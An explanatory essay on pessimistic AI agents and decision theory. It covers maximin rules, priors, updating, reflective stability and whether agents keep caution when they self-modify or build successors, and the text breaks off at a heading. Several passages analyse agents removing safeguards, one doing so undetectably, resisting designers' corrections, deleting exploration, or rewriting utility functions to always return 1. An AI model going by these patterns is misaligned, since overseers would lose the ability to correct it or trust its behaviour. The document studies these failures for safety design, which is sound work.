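# Would a Pessimistic Agent Stay Pessimistic? Learning, Self-Modification and Successors

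## What are a pessimistic agent and a reflectively stable one?

A pessimistic agent is a decision-maker that gives extra weight to bad possibilities. It may believe that unfamiliar actions will probably turn out badly, or it may judge every option by the worst result it takes seriously. Some researchers want to build artificial agents this way as a safeguard against unforeseen harms, but a capable agent might be able to remove the safeguard. Theorists call an agent *reflectively stable* in some respect if, when it can redesign itself or build another agent, it makes only agents that think the same way in that respect.

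Suppose an artificial agent runs a chemical plant. Each morning it can run the plant as usual or try an untested process, and it can also rewrite its own decision-making code. A *policy* is a plan that specifies what to do after every possible history. Two examples are "run as usual forever" and "run as usual until the laboratory reports on the new process, then switch if the report is clean".

### Gloomy beliefs and the worst case

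To compare policies, the agent needs *world-models*, which are hypotheses about its surroundings. Each world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward, given what has happened so far and what the agent does. Suppose this agent has only two, a sound model in which the new process works and a faulty model in which the process wrecks the plant. The agent's *prior* is the probability it assigns to each world-model before it has any evidence.

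The outcomes can be scored from 0 for a wrecked plant to 1 for the best day imaginable. Running as usual is worth 0.6 under either model, while the new process is worth 0.9 if the sound model is true and 0 if the faulty one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines expected utility as the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this standard calculation, an agent that gives the sound model a probability of 0.8 values the new process at 0.72 and tries it. An agent that gives it 0.5 values the process at 0.45 and keeps running the plant as usual. The break-even probability is two thirds, so an agent whose prior puts more than a third on the faulty model won't try the new process. Such a prior is called a *pessimistic prior* because it gives high probability to world-models in which unfamiliar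 actions turn out badly.

The agent updates these probabilities by *conditioning*, which means applying Bayes' rule to the evidence. It multiplies each world-model's probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose a clean laboratory report has a probability of 0.9 if the process is sound and 0.1 if it is faulty. After seeing a clean report, the agent that started at 0.5 raises its probability that the process is sound to 0.9. It now values the new process at 0.81 and switches.

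The other kind of pessimism sits in the decision rule. Instead of averaging over its world-models, the agent looks at the least favourable one for each policy and picks the policy that does best by that standard:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M}\ E_{\nu}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $M$ is the set of world-models the agent considers, and $E_{\nu}^{\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following policy $\pi$ if world-model $\nu$ is true. This is the *worst-case rule*, also called maximin or maxmin expected utility (MMEU). At the plant, it gives the new process a value of 0 and the usual one 0.6. It would give the same values even if the engineers thought the sound model overwhelmingly likely, as long as the faulty model stayed in $M$. If $M$ has only one member, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

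The rule goes back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it a foundation in axioms by proving that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if by this formula, for some set of probability distributions. The most telling condition is aversion to uncertainty, which means that someone who is indifferent between two gambles considers a mixture of them at least as good as either, since a mixture can hedge. The worst-case rule therefore describes a coherent pattern of preference, whether or not it is wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the rule "appears too pessimistic" and describes several milder rules that combine the worst case with the best case or with a best estimate.

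### Why anyone would want such an agent

In a sufficiently complex environment, nobody can list all the harms that an agent should be forbidden to cause. Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from this problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They also consider letting the agent take only actions it has seen a trusted person take in the same situation. This may work for a weak agent in a simple world, but in a complex one the same situation hardly ever recurs.

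Pessimism needs neither the list nor the repetition. A well-equipped agent can entertain a hypothesis that agrees with the plant's whole record to date and in which the new process ends in disaster. A thousand uneventful days of running as usual are no evidence against it, because it predicted them too. As long as the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, or keeps it in the set it minimizes over, the agent will rate the new process as bad, even if nobody has specified what would go wrong.

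If the new process is sound, the cautious agent gives up 0.3 every day and may never find out. Cohen and Hutter report an experimental result from Gaskett (2003) that always maximizing the worst possible return does more harm than good. Their design therefore limits the set of world-models and lets the agent hand a decision to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action for it.

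### Approving of one's own kind

So far the plant's agent has used its code without changing it. Once it considers rewriting that code, it has to judge designs as well as actions. A *successor* is any later agent whose design the present agent chooses, including a modified version of itself. An agent is *reflectively consistent* in some respect if it would approve of a successor that thinks the same way in that respect. *Reflective stability* is a stronger condition, which an agent meets if it would build only successors, or make only self-modifications, that preserve that way of thinking.

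The standard example of the gap between reflective consistency and reflective stability is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve another satisficer as its replacement if it expects the replacement to clear the threshold, so it is reflectively consistent. But it will also approve a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because it can expect a maximizer to clear the threshold too. The satisficer's moderation is therefore not reflectively stable. By contrast, an agent that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips has a stable goal, because under ordinary circumstances it turns down any change that would make it want something else, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

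Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has a reason to become a maximizer and would not merely tolerate the change. A maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer with the same utility function, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers, so becoming one is an easy way to reach the target. A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example where it is the only way. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total is 8.5, which falls short. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 to get 10, raising her expected total to 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

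How much this proves depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9, a maximizer of that utility has no reason to hold out for 10 and the example fails, as others replied in the same discussion. Another reply was that an agent that commits to its whole policy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without modifying itself. Neither reply removes the difference between approving successors of one's own kind and approving only those. A worst-case agent willing to build a worst-case successor meets only the weaker condition, because it might also approve bolder designs.

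Some designs fail even the weaker test. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that causes the best results from now on. Such an agent may wish it could make a credible threat of retaliation. But once the other side has ignored the threat, retaliating would only harm the agent, so it would not retaliate. The agent would therefore prefer a successor that carries out its threats.

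Demski and colleagues also say that a claim of stability has to specify the range of possible modifications and requires some assumption that the environment is fair. They assume that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. Otherwise, if the owner of the plant paid a large enough bonus for deleting a particular line of code, an agent might delete it even if the line was otherwise useful. They also doubt that a desirable property will usually persist in isolation, so one has to look at the rest of the design, which for a pessimist means its goals and its way of updating.

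Stability is attractive for safety because it rules out failures in which an AI system's good properties "uninstall themselves", as Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They add that it may be hard to achieve, since early researchers looked for a utility function that would be indifferent to shutdown, pursue some outside goal and survive self-modification, and did not find one. A stable property can also be a bad one. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that a self-improving AI will tend to correct its ignorance of physics without special effort, but has no such tendency to correct a goal it endorses. If pessimism is stable, excessive pessimism is stable too, and the designers cannot count on the agent to notice the mistake.

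### Keeping to the plan

Beforehand, Sally wants her later self to refuse the 9, but when the moment comes she prefers to accept it. This violates *dynamic consistency*, which requires that what an agent prefers to do after an observation match what it preferred, beforehand, to do in that case. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who decides on Tuesday not to drink whisky before the weekend, however tempting it gets, but drinks it on Wednesday.

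Suppose an agent at the plant plans on Monday to switch if the report is clean. If the report is clean and the agent refuses to switch on Tuesday, it is dynamically inconsistent. If it switches because the report is clean, as it planned, it is not. Dynamic consistency allows the agent to learn, and only requires it to respond to the news as it wanted to in advance.

This matters for self-modification because an agent that expects its later self to depart from the plan has a motive to tamper with that self. Worst-case agents can face this problem. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) notes that preferences of the maxmin kind cannot be dynamically consistent without restrictions on what the agent may observe and on the set of distributions it uses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built around the worst-case rule, is partly an attempt to address this problem.

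### Three ways for caution to end

The plant's agent might stop being cautious because evidence removes the grounds for caution, because it changes its own rule, or because it builds a successor with a different one.

In the earlier example, a clean report moved the agent with the gloomy prior from 0.5 to 0.9. Evidence can also change a worst-case agent's choice, though less easily. For a set of world-models, conditioning means updating each member separately and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* defines it, dropping any member that gave the observation a probability of zero. If the faulty model gave a clean report a probability of 0.1, it stays in the set after such a report, and the new process still scores 0. If the faulty model gave a clean report a probability of zero, it is dropped, only the sound model remains, and the agent switches without changing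 its rule. Similarly, in Cohen and Hutter's design, the probability that the agent defers to its mentor falls towards zero over time, while the formula by which it chooses stays the same.

A change of rule is a different kind of event. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives a simple formal model in which every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that sets the policy the agent will follow at the next step. The agent keeps its policy by choosing it again. A second version lets the agent change its utility function instead. Neither version lets the agent edit its beliefs, but an agent could also shed its pessimism by deleting the faulty model from the hypotheses it considers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification more broadly, as any change to the components that govern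 an agent's learning and decisions, including its family of hypotheses, its way of updating and its standard for accepting further edits. According to the paper, an agent that edits these can keep performing well in the short run while later corrections lose their effect.

An agent can build a successor without access to its own code. One reply to Armstrong was that a satisficer that cannot rewrite itself could still build a maximizer. Another was that the maximizer might keep operating unsupervised after its maker was satisfied. Similarly, the plant's agent could remain cautious but hand the new process to an incautious controller.

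Whether the rule is stable and whether cautious behaviour lasts are therefore separate questions. When evidence indicates that the new process is safe, the agent stops being cautious about it but remains cautious about the next untried one, which is roughly what a designer would want. If the agent deletes the rule, it may lose its protection against every later novelty. Cautious behaviour can also continue after the rule is gone. Suppose the worst-case agent rewrites itself overnight as an ordinary maximizer of expected utility that gives each model a probability of 0.5. In the morning it values the new process at 0.45 and runs the plant as usual, so nobody watching the plant could detect the change. If the laboratory then sends a clean report, which had a probability of 0.1 under the faulty model, the new agent starts the untested process, whereas the old one would have kept running the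 plant as usual.

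## How does pessimism in the beliefs differ from pessimism in the decision rule?

A single decision reveals little about whether an agent's pessimism lies in its beliefs or in its decision rule. The plant's agent, for example, could replace its worst-case rule with an even-handed prior and still make the same choice the next morning. A bet on a coin makes it easier to work out when the two kinds of pessimism lead to the same choice and when they don't.

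The example comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, whose 2014 essay series ends with *Knightian uncertainty*. The term, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight, means uncertainty that a person cannot express as a probability. Soares was answering a friend he calls Sir Percy, who claimed to follow the worst-case rule whenever he had such uncertainty.

### Sir Percy's coin

Someone has tossed a coin that may be weighted, and Sir Percy knows only that its chance of landing heads was between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on heads costs 50 cents and pays 110 cents if the coin landed heads, and a bet on tails has the same terms. Suppose he values every cent equally, so money can stand in for utility. If the chance of heads is $p$, his expected profit in cents is $110p - 50$ from betting on heads and $110(1-p) - 50$ from betting on tails.

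| Choice | Profit if $p = 0.4$ | Profit if $p = 0.5$ | Profit if $p = 0.6$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on heads | −6 | +5 | +16 | −6 |
| Bet on tails | +16 | +5 | −6 | −6 |
| Make both bets | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Sir Percy looks only at the last column, so he refuses either bet alone but takes the two together. The worst coin for one bet is the best coin for the other, and with both bets he pays 100 cents and collects 110 however the coin lands.

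A Bayesian who gives heads a single probability can't refuse both bets when they are offered separately. Refusing the bet on heads requires a probability of heads below 5/11, while refusing the bet on tails requires one above 6/11. Soares's first reaction was that he would end up richer than Sir Percy. Sir Percy replied that he accepts the bets when they are offered together, and that he does better in the worst case. Soares grants that refusing two things separately but accepting them together isn't irrational in itself. For example, someone might refuse a blue potion and a green potion that each cause sickness, yet drink both if the combination gave superpowers. The example doesn't explain what Sir Percy would have to believe or want for expected utility to recommend his choices.

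### Perry and Caul

Soares constructs two Bayesians who choose as Sir Percy does. One of them, Paranoid Perry, is certain that nature picks the coin's weighting after seeing which bet he makes, and that it always picks the one that is worst for him. He therefore has a single world-model, in which heads has a chance of 0.4 if he bets on heads and 0.6 if he bets on tails. He expects to lose 6 cents on either bet alone and to gain 10 cents on both together. Since the coin has already landed, he must also think that nature can determine a past outcome in response to his bet.

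Soares uses a tennis match to show how extreme this pessimism is. One of the players, Anabel or Zara, would beat the other 99 times in 100, but Perry doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers him a profit of two dollars for every dollar he stakes on either player. A Bayesian who thought each player equally likely to be the stronger one would expect to gain 50 cents per dollar. Perry expects to lose 97 cents, because he believes that whichever player he bets on will turn out to be the weaker one.

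Cautious Caul instead has unusual preferences. He thinks that a world exists for each possible weighting, with a sliver of himself in each. He cares only about the sliver that faces the worst odds, given what he does. If he bets on heads, that sliver is in the world where heads has a chance of 0.4, and he would give up any amount in the other worlds to make that sliver better off.

Caul judges a bet by its expected value under the worst odds he considers possible. At a hundred to one he would bet on Anabel, because even in the world where she is the weaker player he expects to gain 1 cent per dollar bet. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would refuse, because Anabel might lose. Like Caul, the worst-case rule averages over outcomes within each world-model.

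Soares built the pair to show that Bayesian theory has room for Sir Percy's preferences, though he went on to argue against having them. A Bayesian with an ordinary pessimistic prior can also refuse both bets. Suppose a bettor thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of heads, and assigns probability $q$ to the bookmaker knowing which and offering only the losing side. The value of whichever bet the bookmaker offers is then $5(1-q) - 6q$ cents, so the bettor refuses when $q$ is above 5/11.

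### A flip that nature cannot foresee

Perry's belief is about timing, and timing also matters to Sir Percy. Suppose Sir Percy can agree to bet and let his own fair coin pick the side. He has an even chance of holding either bet, and because gains on one side offset losses on the other, his expected profit is 5 cents whatever the weighting. Since this is also his worst case, he bets.

This assumes that he averages over the flip before he looks for the worst weighting. Reversing the two steps gives a different answer:

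$$\min_{p}\left[\tfrac12(110p-50)+\tfrac12\big(110(1-p)-50\big)\right]=5$$

$$\tfrac12\min_{p}\,(110p-50)+\tfrac12\min_{p}\,\big(110(1-p)-50\big)=-6$$

The value of 5 is right if nature chooses the weighting without knowing how the flip will land, and −6 is right if nature sees the flip and can then choose a different weighting for each side. Perry would refuse the bet if he thought nature could see the result of the flip, but he would take it if he thought nature could see only his decision to flip.

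Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, treat the worst-case rule as a game against a bookie who picks the probabilities. They show that the agent's best decision can depend on whether the bookie picks them before or after an observation that both players see. They don't think most agents face such a bookie. An agent may prepare for the worst because it knows only that the true probabilities lie somewhere in a set, but it still has to decide which worst case to prepare for.

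Economists have argued about the coin flip since 1961, when Howard Raiffa proposed it in reply to Daniel Ellsberg's argument that people prefer known odds to unknown ones. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) explains Raiffa's point that a person can remove all the ambiguity from the decision by flipping a coin mentally. The paper also shows that someone who draws up a contract can exploit the other party's aversion to ambiguity if and only if that party cannot randomize.

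Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that a coin flip made before the uncertain event is settled gives no protection. Their example is a bet that the temperature will reach 20°C in Athens or in Beijing. Someone who knows neither city and flips a coin to choose between them will hold an ambiguous bet however the coin lands, and now has to consider two unfamiliar cities instead of one. Akita and Nakamura accept that a flip made after the event does hedge, since it evens out the payoffs across the possibilities. In Soares's story the weighted coin has already landed, so Sir Percy's flip is a hedge by their standard too. But the hedge works only if he abides by the result. Once he sees his own coin land heads, he holds a plain bet on heads, which the rule again values at minus 6.

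In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) presented both views of the coin flip to participants in a laboratory. Participants could bet on drawing a white ball from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or on drawing green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Some could also choose to have a third party pick green or yellow for them by flipping a fair coin after the draw. One video explained that the flip wins half the time whichever colour is drawn, and another that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

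Among participants who saw both videos and could choose the third party's flip, 23% bet on white, compared with 37% of those who had the same options but saw no video. When participants could only imagine the flip, 58% bet on white with both videos and 45% without. The groups had only 54 to 60 people each, and neither change is statistically clear. The gap between 58% and 23% is much clearer, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. It suggests that people accept the hedge more readily when somebody else will carry it out. Aversion to ambiguity does not easily explain why 23% bet on white, since the flip offered them a 50% chance instead of 49%.

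### The minimax theorem and the least favourable prior

The *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which it makes no difference who moves first:

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\nu\in M}E_{\nu}^{\sigma}[U]=\min_{\nu\in M}\,\max_{\sigma}E_{\nu}^{\sigma}[U]$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy $\sigma$, which may be random, and nature replies with the worst world-model in $M$. On the right, nature commits to a world-model and the agent replies with the best policy. The left side is never larger than the right, because the player who replies has an advantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides are equal in finite two-player games if both players can randomize.

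A more general version requires the set of policies and the set of world-models to be convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and compact, roughly, if it is bounded and contains its limits. The payoff must also be continuous, concave in the agent's choice and convex in nature's. Expected utility satisfies the last two conditions because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts.

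Sir Percy's coin shows why he and nature both need mixtures. If he can only refuse the bet or call heads or tails, the most he can guarantee himself is 0. But if nature has to move first, its most damaging choice is a fair coin, on which he expects 5. Letting him flip a coin of his own to decide his call raises the left side from 0 to 5 and closes the gap. Now suppose the only possible weightings are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. If nature had to commit openly to one of them, Sir Percy would bet on the likelier outcome and expect 16. Nature can hold him to 5 only by mixing the two weightings evenly.

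That even mixture is a *least favourable prior*, meaning the prior over the set that makes the best achievable expected utility as low as possible. For Sir Percy, any prior that makes heads and tails equally likely will do. If one side were likelier, he could expect to earn more than 5 by betting on it. This prior is not itself pessimistic. Grünwald and Halpern observe that the worst-case solution is often the best choice under a "maximum entropy" prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. They also prove that, for finite problems and a closed set of distributions, some worst-case policy maximizes expected utility under a least favourable prior.

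In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, Kuzmics (2017) concludes from a theorem Wald published in 1947 that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but will always choose as if maximizing it. As Kuzmics and colleagues point out, they must be able to randomize and stick to the result. A worst-case agent could therefore hand Sir Percy's decision to a Bayesian successor with an even prior and lose nothing by its own standard, provided the successor broke the tie between heads, tails and the flip by choosing the flip.

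But the "as if" prior changes with the options, whereas an ordinary Bayesian uses the same prior whichever bet is available. If Sir Percy can bet only on heads, he acts as if the chance of heads were at most 5/11. If he can bet only on tails, he acts as if it were at least 6/11.

### What evidence can correct

The least favourable prior also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If the plant's agent has to choose between its two processes immediately, any prior that gives the faulty model a probability of at least one third, the Bayesian's break-even point, is least favourable.

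Now suppose the laboratory report, which is right nine times in ten, will arrive before the decision. The policy "switch if the report is clean" is worth 0.87 under the sound model and 0.54 under the faulty one. The worst-case agent still prefers to run as usual, which is worth 0.6 under either model. To make the same choice, a Bayesian must now put a probability of at least 9/11 on the faulty model, instead of a third. With any less, it would switch after a clean report.

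Evidence can weaken an ordinary pessimistic prior. Suppose the suspicious bettor thinks the probability that the bookmaker is cheating is 0.8. The bettor expects to lose 3.8 cents and refuses the bet. Now suppose something forces the bettor to make a hundred bets anyway, each on a new coin, and fifty of them win. If the bookmaker were cheating, about forty wins would be expected. The record is 7.7 times as probable if the bookmaker is honest, so the bettor's probability of cheating falls to 0.34, and the next bet is worth a little over 1 cent. Even a bettor who started at 0.99 would find the bet worth taking after about 235 bets if half of them won.

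Perry gives his belief a probability of 1, and conditioning can never lower that. He has no rival world-model, so he attributes his fifty wins to luck and expects to lose the next bet. His case is extreme, and a designer who wants pessimism that evidence can correct has to give some probability to a more favourable world. Caul, by contrast, might learn that fewer worlds exist than he thought, but no fact about coins would give him a reason to care about a different one.

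A worst-case agent responds to evidence only if the evidence changes its set. Suppose Sir Percy watches a hundred more tosses of the same coin, and sixty land heads. A Bayesian who started with equal weights on a 0.4 coin and a 0.6 coin would now be almost certain that it is the 0.6 coin, and would value a bet on heads at nearly 16 cents. But if Sir Percy's set consists of the possible coins themselves, they all stay in it, because any of them could have produced this record. Each coin's chance of heads on the next toss is also the same as before, so he still values the bet at minus 6 cents.

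He would learn if he had a different set. A mixture of world-models is also a world-model, so his set could contain the mixtures of the two coins that put a weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on the 0.6 coin. At first the lowest chance of heads in this set is 0.42, so he refuses the bet. After the sixty heads, conditioning has raised the lowest weight from 0.1 to 0.997, and his worst case is a profit of nearly 16 cents. His decision rule is the same in both versions. Conditioning can also widen the range of probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern discuss *dilation*, in which the range widens whatever the observation turns out to be.

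### Probabilities over sets of models

The two kinds of pessimism can also go together in one agent. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a whole set of world-models, and the agent gives each of these sets a probability. It takes the worst case within each set and then averages the results:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\nu\in M_i}E_{\nu}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $M_i$ is the set that makes up hypothesis $i$, and $w_i$ is its probability. This is ordinary expected utility if every set has only one member, and the plain worst-case rule if there is only one set.

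Suppose the plant's agent assigns probability 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor that destroys the plant whatever the agent does. Every policy has a worst case of 0 under this hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore lowers the value of running as usual from 0.6 to 0.57 and scales down the value of every other policy in the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. A hypothesis that guaranteed bliss whatever the agent did would also leave the ranking unchanged. An agent that instead put the meteor into a single set of possibilities and applied the plain worst-case rule would score every policy at 0 and have no basis for choosing between them.

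The difference is even clearer when one policy does slightly better in the disaster. Suppose the staff could spend the day saying goodbye to their families, which is worth 0.01 if the meteor comes and 0.3 if it doesn't. Under the plain worst-case rule, this beats running the plant as usual, 0.01 to 0. The mixed agent values it at about 0.29, against 0.57 for running as usual, so it keeps the plant going.

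A hypothesis that makes only the new process look bad still affects the agent's choice. Leaving the meteor aside, suppose the agent gives probability $w$ to a set that contains both the sound and the faulty model, and the rest to the sound model alone. The new process is then worth $0.9(1-w)$, and the agent refuses it if $w$ is above a third, which is the same threshold as for the ordinary pessimistic prior. A hypothesis under which disaster follows unless the agent does one particular thing also affects the choice, in proportion to its probability.

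The formula doesn't specify which doubts should have probabilities and which should go inside the sets. Soares left this open for Perry and Caul too. If the agent put every doubt into a single set, including how a fair coin will land, it would refuse any gamble it could lose. Infra-Bayesians reserve the sets for parts of the world that the agent cannot model precisely, for instance because they are more complex than the agent, and use probabilities for the regularities it can hope to learn.

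## Would an agent with a pessimistic prior want to change it?

An expected-utility maximizer that can rewrite its prior judges the rewrite by the prior it already has. Suppose such an agent can join a venture that has a utility of 1 if it is benign and −5 if it is harmful, or abstain for a utility of 0. The agent gives harm a probability of 0.4, so it values the venture at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4 and abstains. An engineer now offers to replace it with a successor that differs only in giving harm a probability of 0.05.

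The successor would value the venture at 0.7 and join. But the agent deciding on the offer still thinks the chance of harm is 0.4, so it values the venture at −1.4. Accepting the offer would mean joining, and it values refusing at 0, so it refuses.

The argument is general because a successor, whatever it believes, will do something after every possible history and therefore follows some policy. An agent with prior $p$ values a policy $\pi$ at

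$$V_p(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} p(\nu)\,E_{\nu}^{\pi}[U]$$

Let $\pi_p$ be the policy with the highest value on this scale. A successor with the same prior, goals and decision rule will follow $\pi_p$, so no other successor can score higher.

However, the agent has reason to reject a successor with a different prior only if that prior would lead to different choices. The break-even probability of harm is one sixth, so a successor that put it at 0.2 would also abstain, and the agent would accept it. Now suppose a test that is right nine times in ten will report before the decision. The agent plans to join if the result is clean, and this plan has an expected value of 0.34 before the test. Any successor that puts the probability of harm between about 0.02 and 0.64 would do the same, including the one the agent has just turned down. A successor that put it at 0.7 would abstain even after a clean result,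 so the agent would reject it as too pessimistic.

### Why updating doesn't upset the plan

After a clean test, the agent lowers its probability of harm from 0.4 to 0.07. It accepts this change in advance because the value of a policy splits into one term for each possible observation $o$:

$$V_p(\pi)=\sum_{o} p(o)\,E_p[U\mid o,\pi(o)]$$

Before the test, the agent picks, for each possible result, the action that maximizes that result's term. Afterwards, it maximizes the term for the result it saw, without the constant factor $p(o)$, so it picks the same action. This is why Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent.

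The split works only if the agent's response to one observation doesn't affect what happens after another. Demski and colleagues discuss an exception called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, committing to pay has an expected value of $45, but an agent that has already seen heads only loses $10 by paying. The agent would therefore want to bind its later self beforehand, but it would have no reason to change its estimate of the coin or of anything else.

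The agent also cannot expect its beliefs to move in a known direction. A clean test would lower its probability of harm to 0.07 and an adverse one would raise it to 0.86, but the average, weighted by the probability the agent gives each result, equals its current 0.4. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* supports this principle with a betting argument. Suppose the agent gives "benign" a probability of 0.6 today but expects the figure to average 0.7 tomorrow. It will sell a bookie a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the venture is benign, and buy from the bookie a 70-cent certificate that pays tomorrow's probability in dollars. Tomorrow the agent will buy the ticket back at a price equal to that probability, which is also what the bookie owes on the certificate, so the two payments cancel and the bookie keeps 10 cents.

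The principle still allows an agent to think that it will probably become more optimistic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that someone who gives an event a probability of 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gives "benign" a probability of 0.6 can put the chance of ever reaching the successor's 0.95 at up to 63%. But if it puts the chance at 63%, it must expect to become certain of harm in the other 37% of cases, so it can't adopt the higher probability now.

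### Optimists keep their priors too

An agent whose prior probability of harm is 0.05 values joining at 0.7. It values a pessimistic replacement at 0, because the replacement would abstain, so it refuses to be replaced for the same reason the pessimist refused. The argument therefore doesn't show that either agent is right.

Yudkowsky calls a property like this a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, meaning that it can take several forms and an agent with any one of them wants to keep that form, other things being equal. His main example is goals, such as making paperclips, but priors are similar, since a Bayesian wants its copies to have its own prior or an updated version of it.

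Yudkowsky thinks flaws in a prior might therefore persist, including vulnerability to Pascal's mugging, in which someone controls an agent by threatening an enormous but extremely improbable harm. A commenter replied that designers could instead build a system that defers to human judgement about its prior. Another participant doubted this would work, because a system that predicts human judgements might learn a simple rule that fits its training but fails in the same unusual cases.

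### Scoring the future by present standards

The argument assumes that the agent correctly predicts what its successor will do and judges the result by its own current standards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, compares an agent that meets both conditions with two that don't.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
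|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Present | The modified one | Makes only harmless changes |
| Ignorant | Present | The present one | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Wants to become easy to please |

In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function. A hedonistic agent makes the function always return 1, because it scores the future by the function it will have then. A realistic agent leaves the function alone, because it would win fewer games if any move satisfied it. An ignorant agent expects to play the same way whether or not it changes the function, so it might damage itself by accident.

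Similar mistakes about beliefs could lead an agent to replace its pessimistic prior. If it rated each successor by how well that successor expected to do, it would give the optimistic successor 0.7 and a successor certain of safety 1. If it wrongly expected to keep abstaining after the change, it would rate both keeping and replacing its prior at 0, and might accept the replacement.

Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy a realistic agent switches to will still choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Installing a different prior amounts to choosing a different policy, so the result covers its effect on behaviour. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an optimal agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict gain to do so. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that breaks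 ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

Many learning systems don't meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of model-free reinforcement learners, which learn how much reward actions bring without predicting their consequences. We can infer little from the argument about whether such a system would keep its caution.

Meeting the conditions also has drawbacks. A realistic agent resists its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function, and by the same reasoning it would resist a new prior. Everitt and colleagues add that it may delete random exploration its designers have built in, because exploring usually lowers expected utility. Designers therefore can't rely on built-in exploration to correct an overly pessimistic prior.

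### Mistakes and the cost of thinking

Real agents also make errors, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) separates wrong beliefs from imperfect choices. An agent that has wrong beliefs but optimizes perfectly can lose no more with the ability to modify itself than without it, because it never makes a change that looks bad by its own beliefs. Excessive pessimism lowers such an agent's performance, but self-modification doesn't make the loss larger.

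Imperfect choice is more dangerous. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose decisions can each fall short of the best by up to $\epsilon$ and that multiplies the value of each later step by a further factor of $\gamma$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound reaches 10 by step 67, which is everything the agent could have earned from then on. The bound grows because of discounting. A disaster far enough in the future reduces the value the agent expects today by less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a successor that will cause it. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, the corresponding formula from Tětek and colleagues gives a loss of at most about 1.65 at any step. These are worst cases, and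 they don't claim that every such agent would do so badly, but a careless pessimist might lose its caution through a series of edits that each seemed unimportant at the time.

An agent may also drop its prior to save effort. If consulting all its world-models lowers its payoff by 0.1, a simple rule to abstain from such ventures beats deliberation when no test is coming. When a test is coming, deliberation is worth 0.34 − 0.1 = 0.24, so the agent does better to keep its world-models. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski adds that an agent unsure of its own future choices may prefer to commit to a mediocre plan so that it knows what it will do.

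Some agents might skip this reasoning and select edits by how well they perform on the data so far. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that such selection can overfit, and proves that a standard guarantee of accurate learning still holds if and only if the complexity of every hypothesis class the agent could reach through its edits stays within one fixed limit. A pessimist has a particular reason to avoid this method, because if it has always abstained, its record contains no disasters, and deleting the world-models that predict them will not appear to hurt its performance.

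### Rivals who can read the prior

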